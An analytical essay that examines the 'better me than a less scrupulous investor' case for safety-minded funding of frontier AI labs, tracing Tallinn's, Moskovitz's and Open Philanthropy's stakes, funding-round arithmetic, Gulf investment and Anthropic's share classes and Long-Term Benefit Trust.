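# The "better me than a less scrupulous investor" argument for backing frontier AI labs

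## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general AI models. He invested because he thought advanced AI was a threat. He told Semafor in 2023 that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

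The reasoning behind that remark is that a promising lab will get its money from someone. If a careful person declines to invest, a less careful one will take the same shares, along with their votes and profits, so the careful person had better buy them. Several other rich people and foundations worried about AI have also backed labs, for reasons that overlap with Tallinn's. Tallinn had lost enthusiasm for the plan by the time he described it to Semafor. Dina (2026) has since reported, in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, that he wants a halt to the training of new models.

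### How money gets into a frontier lab

A young company without profits pays for its staff and computers by selling new shares in funding rounds. In each round, the buyers and the founders agree on what the whole company is worth, which determines how much of it each buyer's money buys. An investor who puts in $10 million gets a tenth of a company worth $100 million after the round. Early rounds are called Series A, then Series B. One investor usually leads the round and settles the price and terms that the others accept. Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A led by Tallinn.

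A share is a fraction of a company's ownership. Its holder has a claim on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys the company, and usually a vote for directors. Some companies also issue non-voting shares, which carry the claim on profits but no vote on general company matters. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, shareholders who want cash for their shares must find a private buyer.

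The board of directors hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the biggest decisions. Owning shares does not automatically give an investor a board seat, though a large investor may bargain for one. For example, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in connection with its Series C funding round, according to Anthropic's announcement. A board observer may attend meetings but cannot vote. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was a board observer at Anthropic, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

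A grant gives the donor no ownership and no share of later profits. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so its early backers gave grants and donations. A donor can still ask for something in return. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, records a 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI together with a seat on OpenAI's board. The seat went to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, the organisation that recommended the grant.

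Most of the evidence about the argument comes from four cases. The Series B date comes from Pipeseed, an investor database, and the list of the round's buyers comes from Anthropic.

| Lab and date | Main safety-minded backers | Sum | Form of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, from 2011 | Tallinn | Part of the $100 million or more he had put into startups by 2023 | Shares and a board seat |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Grant with a board seat |
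| Anthropic Series A, May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | $124 million (whole round) | Shares; Tallinn declined a board seat |
| Anthropic Series B, April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | $580 million (whole round) | Shares, about $500 million of them non-voting |

The Center for Emerging Risk Research is a nonprofit since renamed Polaris Ventures, and Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Not everyone in these rounds invested with safety in mind, at least not publicly. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also bought into the Series A.

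All of these sums are small by later standards. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. That round was more than 500 times the size of the Series A and bought investors between 6 and 7 percent of the company. A $100 million investment from Tallinn would have made up about 0.15 percent of the round. If displacing other investors achieves anything, an individual has a far better chance of achieving it in an early round.

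### The five premises

Spelled out, the case for buying the stake has five parts.

1. The round would fill without the safety-minded investor. If she declines, the lab raises the same money from a replacement investor.
2. The replacement investor would be less careful than she is.
3. The stake lets its holder act differently, in some way that affects what the lab does.
4. She will in fact act differently, and it will work.
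5. The gain exceeds the costs of taking part.

The first premise, that someone else would supply the same money if the investor declined, can fail in two ways. Without her, the lab might raise less money or raise it later. Or the founders might enlarge the round to include a backer they like, so that her money adds to the other investors' money instead of replacing some of it. In both cases the lab gets more money because she invested, or gets it sooner, which she hoped to avoid.

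Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how a backer could satisfy the first premise and still displace no one. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that OpenAI had significant sources of revenue besides the grant. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter recalled the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, as a friendly invitation with "no worries if not", unlike that of a company selling a seat to avoid a bad deal elsewhere. If that is right, OpenAI did not need the money, but there may also have been no rival donor waiting to take the seat. Without Karnofsky, the board may simply have had one director fewer. The grant could still have been a good idea, but the case for it would have to rest on something other than keeping out a worse replacement.

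In the second premise, "less careful" must mean that the replacement would do something worse with the stake. A pension fund that never thinks about AI risk and never contacts management is careless in one sense, but it does little harm as a shareholder. A venture fund that uses its board seat to press for earlier releases could do more harm. The argument depends on the difference between what the investor and the replacement would do with the same shares, so the investor's own good intentions are not enough to establish it.

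The third premise is that the investor has the power to act differently from whoever would have replaced them. Tallinn did not want a seat on Anthropic's board and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Steve Hsu that each individual stakeholder had less and less voice as Anthropic's board grew, and that he did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do. This doesn't quite defeat the premise, because an investor can also act differently by holding back. If the replacement would have pushed for speed, a shareholder who doesn't push has improved things a little. I read "displace money that doesn't care" as relying on this weaker version of the premise, which requires much less of the investor but also implies a much smaller benefit.

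The fourth premise is separate from the third because someone can have a power without using it well. A director may raise a concern and lose the vote, or keep quiet to preserve good relations, and outsiders will struggle to tell which happened. Another comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* points out that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member made. Open Philanthropy did at least decide in advance that its first question for later review would be whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking.

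The downsides in the fifth premise include much more than the money spent. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The inference is plausible, but it shows only that the endorsement had value, not how much harm it did. Tallinn had a different concern about Anthropic. He welcomed a lab focused on safety, but told Semafor that founding it was also "proliferation", since one more competitor might speed everyone up. He turned down the board seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk.

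A little arithmetic shows how the premises interact. Let *q* be the probability that the round would fill anyway, *b* the benefit of having the careful holder in place of the replacement, *d* the net harm done if the lab gets money it would otherwise have lacked, and *c* the cost of taking part. The expected value of investing is then roughly

*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *d* − *c*.

Suppose the investor is 90 percent sure that the round would fill without her. Ignoring *c*, she should still decline if *d* is more than nine times *b*. It could easily be that much larger, because *d* is the effect of the money itself, while *b* is only the effect of who holds the shares. Doubts about the middle premises also make *b* smaller. If she gives the second, third and fourth premises a 50 percent chance each, conditional on the ones before, *b* is an eighth of what it would be if all three were certain.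 These numbers are only illustrations, but if she thinks the lab is dangerous, "the money would probably have come from somewhere" is too weak a reason to invest.

### Influence and proceeds

So far the argument has relied on the influence route, in which a stake does good because its owner can change how the lab behaves. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the purest example, since a grant earns the funder no profits. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, particularly on having a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

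In one version of the argument, the stake does good because its owner will spend the profits on AI safety. Tallinn has described his own policy in roughly these terms. He adds that his giving is needed most in scenarios where AI advances fastest, which are also those where shares in a successful lab should gain the most.

The proceeds route keeps the first and last premises and changes the ones between. The replacement investor no longer has to be a worse shareholder, as long as he would have spent the profits on something less useful. Non-voting shares are enough, because the route doesn't depend on votes or board seats. It does require that the profits turn into cash while there is still time to use it, and that the spending buy enough safety to outweigh any speedup the investment gave the lab.

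An investor can seek both influence and profit, but the two goals conflict. A shareholder who persuades a lab to delay a lucrative product probably lowers the value of her own shares, at least for a while, and one who is counting on the proceeds has a reason not to try. It is hard to tell which goal best describes Moskovitz's position. He said that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", which sounds like influence. In early 2025, however, the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to the article that Jacobine quoted. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot judge what the proceeds will pay for.

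### Three arguments that sound similar

People often defend an investment by saying that the technology would have arrived anyway, which is only the first premise of the argument. At most, this premise shows that the investor made no difference, and so didn't improve anything. It may answer someone who blames the investor, but it isn't a reason to invest.

Developers have their own version, in which the worse replacement is another lab. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises Anthropic's reasoning as the claim that a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise labs that care less will set it. Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, once had a related plan. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to make the situation safer. Tallinn said this stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, one of which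 he had helped to fund, had joined the race.

Someone can accept either of the two arguments without the other. They might think the world is better with Anthropic in it and not care who owns the shares. For them, *d* in the formula above is negative because the lab's growth is itself a benefit, so an investor doesn't need to displace anyone. Or they might think that no such lab should exist, but that a worried shareholder is better than an indifferent one because this lab will get its money regardless. In 2023 Tallinn was nearer to this second view. He called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen, but said he was not sure that anyone should be doing what it does.

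Investing purely to earn money for donation is also different. A donor who does this buys shares in a lab because she expects them to rise, just as she might buy shares in a shipping company, and she would switch if she expected a better return elsewhere. She doesn't claim that the lab is in better hands because of her, and her reasoning doesn't depend on what the replacement investor would be like. The proceeds route is easy to confuse with this because both end in a donation, but its defenders argue that these profits will exist whoever holds the shares, and will do more good with a holder who spends them on AI safety than with the one who would otherwise have had them.

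## Would other investors have filled the round, and would they have been worse?

Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised its $124 million without him. In an online exchange with Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, he wrote that if he and Moskovitz had stayed out of the Series A, the founders would have found it no harder to set up the company or raise an equivalent sum. They might even have got a better valuation, giving up less of the company for the same money. In most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capital firms funded Anthropic from the start, as they had several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He said these firms were absent because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders did not want the profit motive to play a big part in the early strategy.

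Ellen thought the founders would have struggled more without the two men. He argued that the founders would have struggled even more if the whole community of people worried about AI risk had treated the new company as another source of danger, because Anthropic drew much of its support from that community. He admitted that the community would then have lost its influence over Anthropic and any profits from it, but he still thought coordinating against the creation of another lab would have been better.

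Tallinn then conceded that being able to point to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. Ellen conceded that venture firms were probably interested enough by then to supply a few hundred million dollars. Tallinn led the round, so he saw it more closely than most people, but he was also answering critics who blamed him for funding it.

### What investors wanted in 2021

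Anj Midha, another early backer, gives an account that fits poorly with Tallinn's. Anthropic had only about 40 people by its Series B, and a year earlier it was a harder sell. The podcast 20VC (2026) advertised its interview with Midha as covering "the 21 VCs who said 'No'". According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs*, an automated summary of the interview, Midha introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists and 21 of them passed. Members of Anthropic's team had worked on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but most of the investors reportedly asked what it was. The founders also reportedly cut their target from $500 million to $100 million.

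Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, remembers a similar mood. AI "was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing", she said in *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026). The company had no public product or revenue, and it wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. In the week of the launch, the investor Matt Clifford wrote in Thoughts in Between's *TiB 167* that it had almost become conventional wisdom that startups could not compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on general AI. But the venture capitalist Ash Fontana, with whom Clifford had just recorded a podcast, thought founders could still build general AI companies.

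If the founders did cut their target by four fifths, the round could have taken more money. Tallinn's investment would then have added at least partly to the lab's funds, without displacing another investor.

One reason to discount Midha's account is that it covers only the firms he approached, one of which didn't refuse, and a round can fill with very few investors. Another is that he told it five years later and it flatters him, since a16z's *Anjney Midha*, his profile at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists Anthropic among his own early investments. It is also hard to tell whether the founders preferred sympathetic billionaires or settled for them, because the shareholders would be the same. Anthropic reported Dario Amodei saying in 2021 that he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission", but that doesn't help, because he would have said it in either case.

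Share prices offer a partial check on Tallinn's remark about valuation. *Anthropic Report* (2024), from Notice, a firm that compiles data on private companies, gives a price of $2.57 a share for the Series A and $11.23 for the Series B eleven months later. This suggests that the first investors got a bargain and that others might have paid more. But the Series B was led by Bankman-Fried, another safety-minded backer, so its price is poor evidence of what an ordinary venture firm would have offered. Notice lists the same $11.23 for the Series C in spring 2023, when Spark Capital's partner joined the board. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous. If conventional investors paid no more in 2023 than Bankman-Fried had in 2022, they seem unlikely to have bid up the price in 2021, although a slump in technology shares between those dates weakens the comparison. Notice's figures may also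 be unreliable, since its total for the Series B is far above the $580 million that Anthropic announced.

Tallinn's comparison with other OpenAI offshoots doesn't settle the question either. The best known, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, raised billions in 2024 and 2025, in a very different market.

Anthropic would probably have raised some money in 2021 without Tallinn. Its founders had an outstanding record, and Eric Schmidt, who was not known for backing AI safety, invested in the round. But a smaller or later round seems more likely than an identical one. If the odds of the round filling anyway were even, the formula in the previous section implies that the investor should decline once the harm from extra money exceeds the benefit of displacement, rather than only when the harm is nine times as large.

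### One refusal or many

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. He mainly didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or get involved in something he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Anthropic raised its money without him, but Tallinn was harder to replace because he led the round.

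Safety-minded investors also tend to decide alike. Tallinn has said that his investment policy is correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. If the same arguments persuade all of them, the realistic alternative to Tallinn's investment may be a round with no safety-minded investors. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism for anyone who thinks of a choice as a policy shared with similar people, but Dai suspected that human decisions are only weakly correlated, since people differ in their appetite for risk, ethics and views about AI.

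Ellen's proposal doesn't depend on that theory, because a few rich people who know each other can just talk. Around that time, Tallinn discussed the problem of signalling approval with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Tallinn invested anyway, and he has since said it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

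A joint refusal would have taken away the lead investor, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and perhaps some of the early staff. It would also have left the remaining shares to people who cared less about safety. Whether that would have been worse depends on how those people would have used their shares.

### Who would have bought the shares instead?

Tallinn's explanation of why the founders avoided venture capital weakens his own argument. If they really wanted to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy, they would presumably have gone to other sympathetic rich people had he said no. Semafor reported that Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute, so the founders and their backers already moved in the same circles. Moskovitz might have invested more. In that case Tallinn displaced someone much like himself, and the world gained very little from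 having him invest instead.

A hard-nosed venture firm would have replaced Tallinn only if the lab had run out of sympathetic investors. But according to Midha, such firms were turning the lab down, so part of Tallinn's investment may not have been replaced at all. If sympathetic investors were still available, the replacement was probably no worse than Tallinn.

The argument works best in the middle case, where sympathetic investors can't fill the round and a reluctant firm supplies the rest. A reluctant investor usually wants more in return, such as a lower price or a board seat, so keeping one out could have been worth something. This case is possible, since one of Midha's 22 contacts apparently didn't refuse, but it is a much narrower claim than saying the money would have come from somewhere.

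We also can't be sure how a venture firm would have behaved after filling the round. Amnesty International looked at dozens of leading venture capital firms in 2021 and found that almost none had adequate procedures for checking whether their investments might harm human rights. This is decent evidence that such firms are careless before investing, but weak evidence about how they behave afterwards, since a firm without these procedures may still leave the managers alone, and catastrophic AI risk is quite different from the harms the procedures usually cover.

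Tallinn describes the same habit from inside the industry. He says that investors hardly ever worry that a startup might do more harm than good, and that he can't remember a single case outside AI. He recalled an event at which the heads of big technology companies talked of wanting to create lots of "externalities", the economists' word for side effects on other people, as if these could only be good. He thinks venture capitalists tend to dismiss the idea that AI could be catastrophic mainly because they strongly assume that startups benefit the world and won't treat AI as an exception. Investors with such doubts also find it harder to raise money from others.

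If he is right, the typical replacement would have failed to notice a danger rather than pushed the lab towards one. The damage would depend on whether Anthropic ever needed a shareholder to notice. The nearest thing to a test is Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm whose partner Yasmin Razavi became a director. On joining, she praised the founders' mission to build "reliable and honest AI systems", according to Anthropic. Tallinn could have said the same thing, and her statement doesn't show how she has voted.

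### The 2025 memo on Gulf money

Anthropic has sometimes turned investors away. In March 2024, while FTX's bankruptcy administrators were selling FTX's Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, which cited CNBC. Later that year, Dario Amodei argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

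In July 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told his staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the region, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it.

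His argument resembled Tallinn's. Other labs were already dealing with Gulf governments, and he saw a race to the bottom in which the companies that went furthest gained the most. He wrote that because the industry had no common position, Anthropic was stuck with the problem alone. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that in January OpenAI had launched a $500 billion data centre project with a state-owned Emirati investor among its backers. A lab that refused Gulf money would bear all the consequences of refusing, and the governments would invest in its rivals.

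The memo is some evidence against the view that a frontier lab can always find the same money elsewhere. Four years after the Series A, when Amazon and Google had already invested, Anthropic's chief executive did not think he could easily replace one large group of investors. But he was talking about tens of billions of dollars, and he had a reason to make the need sound pressing to staff who might object.

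Amodei also tried to keep these investors' stakes "purely financial", with no leverage over the company. He doubted that this would fully work, because the implied promise of money in later rounds could give them "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money, may therefore have more influence than a careful individual with identical rights, because the lab hopes the fund will invest again. Displacing such a fund would matter more than displacing a pension scheme, but it would also take a great deal of money.

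Two months later Anthropic closed its $13 billion Series F and named more than a dozen significant investors, including the Qatar Investment Authority, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and funds run by BlackRock. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Gulf sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored.

### Replacement became certain as displacement became negligible

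From 2023 onwards, Anthropic's largest outside backers were technology companies that also sold it computing power. By June 2026 Google held about 14 percent of the company, and a contract capped its holding at 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In April Google had promised up to $40 billion more, $10 billion of it immediately. In late 2025 Microsoft had committed $5 billion and the chip designer Nvidia $10 billion. Venture firms that would once have thought Anthropic far too large for them also invested. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* explains that the firm, which specialises in very young companies, got the chance to buy shares at a $380 billion valuation when Anthropic acquired a startup it had backed.

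The table below shows what $50 million would have bought in successive rounds. The Series C total comes from Notice, and the others come from Anthropic, except for the Series G total. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led that round. For the Series H, Anthropic (2026) listed several dozen buyers, including three memory-chip makers and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company.

| Round | Total raised | Some of the buyers | Share of the round for $50 million |
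|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt | 40% |
| Series C, May 2023 | $446 million | Spark Capital | 11% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority | 0.4% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Point Nine | 0.2% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | Sequoia, MGX, Amazon, Samsung | 0.08% |
| Public offering and private sale, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | Public investors, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft | 0.04% |

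The November sale was Anthropic's initial public offering. Demand was high enough that Anthropic enlarged the offering by about 19 percent and still priced it above its planned range, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Together the two sales raised almost a thousand times as much as the Series A.

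At this scale, the shares would almost certainly have sold without any particular safety-minded investor. A small shortfall wouldn't have slowed the company either, since it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That is enough to use up the money eventually, but $50 million would make no visible difference to a bill of that size.

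Because of the same abundance, a careful buyer achieves very little by displacing another investor. Anyone can buy shares on an exchange, so an investor who misses the offering can buy them the next day. Zinner reports that Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. An investor crowded out of the offering could therefore have bought the same shares for about 7 percent more than the offering price.

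She also couldn't have done much about the suppliers. Five of the seven private buyers already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. The shares they bought carry no vote on general matters, and Zinner traces their firmer rights to their contracts, which cover things like when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of the stock. If a safety-minded investor had bought those shares instead, Broadcom would still have been Anthropic's supplier and potential lender.

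The formula from the previous section can take account of size. Let *f* be the fraction of the round that the investor buys, *B* the benefit if careful people bought the whole round, and *D* the harm if the whole sum were extra money that the lab would otherwise have lacked. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the stake, the value of investing is roughly

*f* × [*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *D*] − *c*.

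As capital became plentiful, *q*, the probability of replacement, rose towards 1, which removed the worry about extra money. Meanwhile *f*, for the same cheque, fell by a factor of almost a thousand. For an investor with $50 million who was 90 percent sure of replacement in 2021 and completely sure in 2026, the expected benefit from displacement, *f* × *q* × *B*, fell from 36 percent of *B* to 0.04 percent. *B* has arguably grown, because Anthropic is far more powerful now and its shareholders' behaviour matters more, but it would have to be almost 900 times as large as it was in 2021 to make up the difference.

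The two premises may have been most compatible around the Series C. By 2023 conventional investors were willing to buy, and $50 million was still 11 percent of the round. *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* puts Spark's investment at $75 million. A careful investor with that much money might have taken the board seat that went to Spark, if Anthropic had been willing to offer it, but this would have mattered only if a single director could change anything.

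## What powers does a shareholder in a frontier lab have?

Spark Capital's partner had one vote on a board of seven, which isn't enough to block a decision alone. Most investors have less power than that. Some can choose directors, while others can only email the chief executive with their concerns. Very few investors could stop a lab from releasing a model that its managers want to release.

| Power | What its holder can do | Can it stop a model release? |
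|---|---|---|
| Electing most of the directors | Change the board, which can dismiss the chief executive | Yes, but slowly and through other people |
| Veto rights | Block the decisions on an agreed list | Only if releases are on the list |
| A board seat | Vote as one director | Only with enough other directors |
| An observer's seat | Attend meetings and speak | No |
| Information rights | Receive accounts and some advance notices | No |
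| Private persuasion | Ask | Only if the managers or directors agree |

Managers decide when a model is ready for release, and the board supervises them. Shareholders don't vote on releases, but investors who elect most of the directors could press them to order a delay and replace any who refused. This could take weeks or months, so it is a better way to change who runs a lab than to stop an imminent launch.

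Investors in private companies often bargain for vetoes over decisions that threaten their money, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Anthropic's investors once had something close to a veto. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by investors. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five votes instead of the usual four. A confidential agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether model releases were among them. By autumn 2026, the charter gave that director a special say only over certain new shares that would dilute existing investors.

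A director sees the board's papers and can try to persuade the other directors. But she owes her duties to the company, even if an investor chose her, so she can't simply vote as the investor asks. A board observer may hear about a planned release in time to object, but she has no vote, so she needs a director to agree with her.

Information is more useful to a shareholder who can act on it. Before its listing, Anthropic had to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The Trust could then ask the directors it had elected to intervene. An investor who received the same notice but had elected no directors could only complain. Listing also makes private information harder to get, because American rules restrict what a public company may tell some shareholders and not others.

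### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of ordinary share. The percentages and board seats below match Zinner's report of the final prospectus of 18 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
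| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders elect the other three directors, and decide any other matter put to all of them, by general vote. The Class F share carries a majority of that vote, so the founders can elect all three directors if they agree among themselves.

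Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it Class N, so someone with a single Class A share has more say in the general vote than both companies combined. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. But all Class A holders share the same 49.9 percent of the vote, so the converted shares dilute the other Class A holders without reducing the founders' majority.

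Even an owner of voting shares may not control how they are voted. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charities that hold Anthropic stock have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

### What 1 percent of the voting shares can do

An investor who owns 1 percent of the Class A shares has 1 percent of 49.9 percent of the general vote:

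0.01 × 49.9% = 0.499%, or about half a percent.

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's total at 13.22 billion shares after the offering. Excluding non-voting shares, 1 percent of Class A would have cost roughly $7 billion at the offering price. An investor with $50 million would have had about 0.0035 percent of the general vote.

If a holder of 1 percent persuaded every other Class A shareholder to oppose the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 to 49.9. If she then changed sides, they would win by slightly more. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

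Her position is even weaker because the founders also hold Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million each. That would give the seven founders around a fifth of the class and bring their combined vote to nearly 60 percent.

Her vote could matter if most of the founders couldn't agree, because the Class F share would then vote in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Her 1 percent of Class A would count as 1 percent of the whole vote, which could decide a very close result. The founders' own Class A shares would also count, and they would outweigh hers by about twenty to one.

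The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, which would still elect only three directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

### What the Trust can do

The Trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Shareholders have no formal say in who the trustees are, even if they own billions of dollars of stock.

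*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the Trust's trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. This is more precise than the account in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would have to advise against it, persuade the directors they had elected, or replace those directors with people who would stop it.

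The trustees would also need to recognise a dangerous release. The four trustees in November were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fairly describes their backgrounds, but trustees can take advice, and they don't need to test models themselves to choose good directors.

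### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz also concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Under the rules, this is true for one board seat, which can determine who has the majority.

One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the Trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Zinner confirms that the final prospectus kept an extra approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats.

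Suppose the designated director tends to side with the founders, and the Trust tries to replace that director. The committee objects, and the employees vote to keep the director. The founders can now count on four of the seven votes, those of the designated director and the three directors elected by the general vote. The Trust has the other three. In this case, the founders and employees have kept control of the board against the Trust's wishes.

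Shareholders have less power if the designated seat is empty. They can reject the Trust's candidate, but the rule as 凤凰网 describes it doesn't let them choose their own, so the board could split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company has kept that rule, an empty seat also helps the founders.

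In October 2026, Anthropic's board had three Trust directors and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi, and Dario Amodei could break a tie. A fourth Trust director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. Nothing suggests that the two groups were voting against each other, but loops urged the Trust to fill the vacancy.

This is not a general power to overrule the Trust. The founders would need the nominating committee to cooperate and then the staff to support them. The Trust would still choose three directors without needing anyone's approval, and it could remove the designated director for misconduct without triggering an employee vote.

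Taking away the Trust's powers altogether would be harder. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a board normally has to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. A class of shares also gets its own vote on changes that would harm its special rights, and the Trust owns the only Class T share. The founders' 50.1 percent is therefore not enough by itself. However, the Trust may have accepted an override in its founding agreement, and loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it that way. The terms of that agreement, which Anthropic published with its October filing, determine whether Mowshowitz is right in the broadest sense, that founders and employees could abolish the Trust and not just win a contested seat.

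### What early investors could vote on

Investors had more opportunities to influence Anthropic while it was private. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind companies usually sell in funding rounds, elected one director, a seat Razavi held by 2026. Founders and other holders of common shares elected two, and the Trust elected four. Tallinn and Moskovitz could at most have helped choose one director in seven, and each new round of voting shares reduced their share of that vote.

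Shareholders could also amend the Trust's provisions. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site that may have misread the complicated charter, this required either 75 percent of the voting power or majorities of both the founders' shares and the preferred shares until November 2025. The site reports that the first threshold then rose to 85 percent, and the alternative required 75 percent of the founders' voting common shares. In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes.

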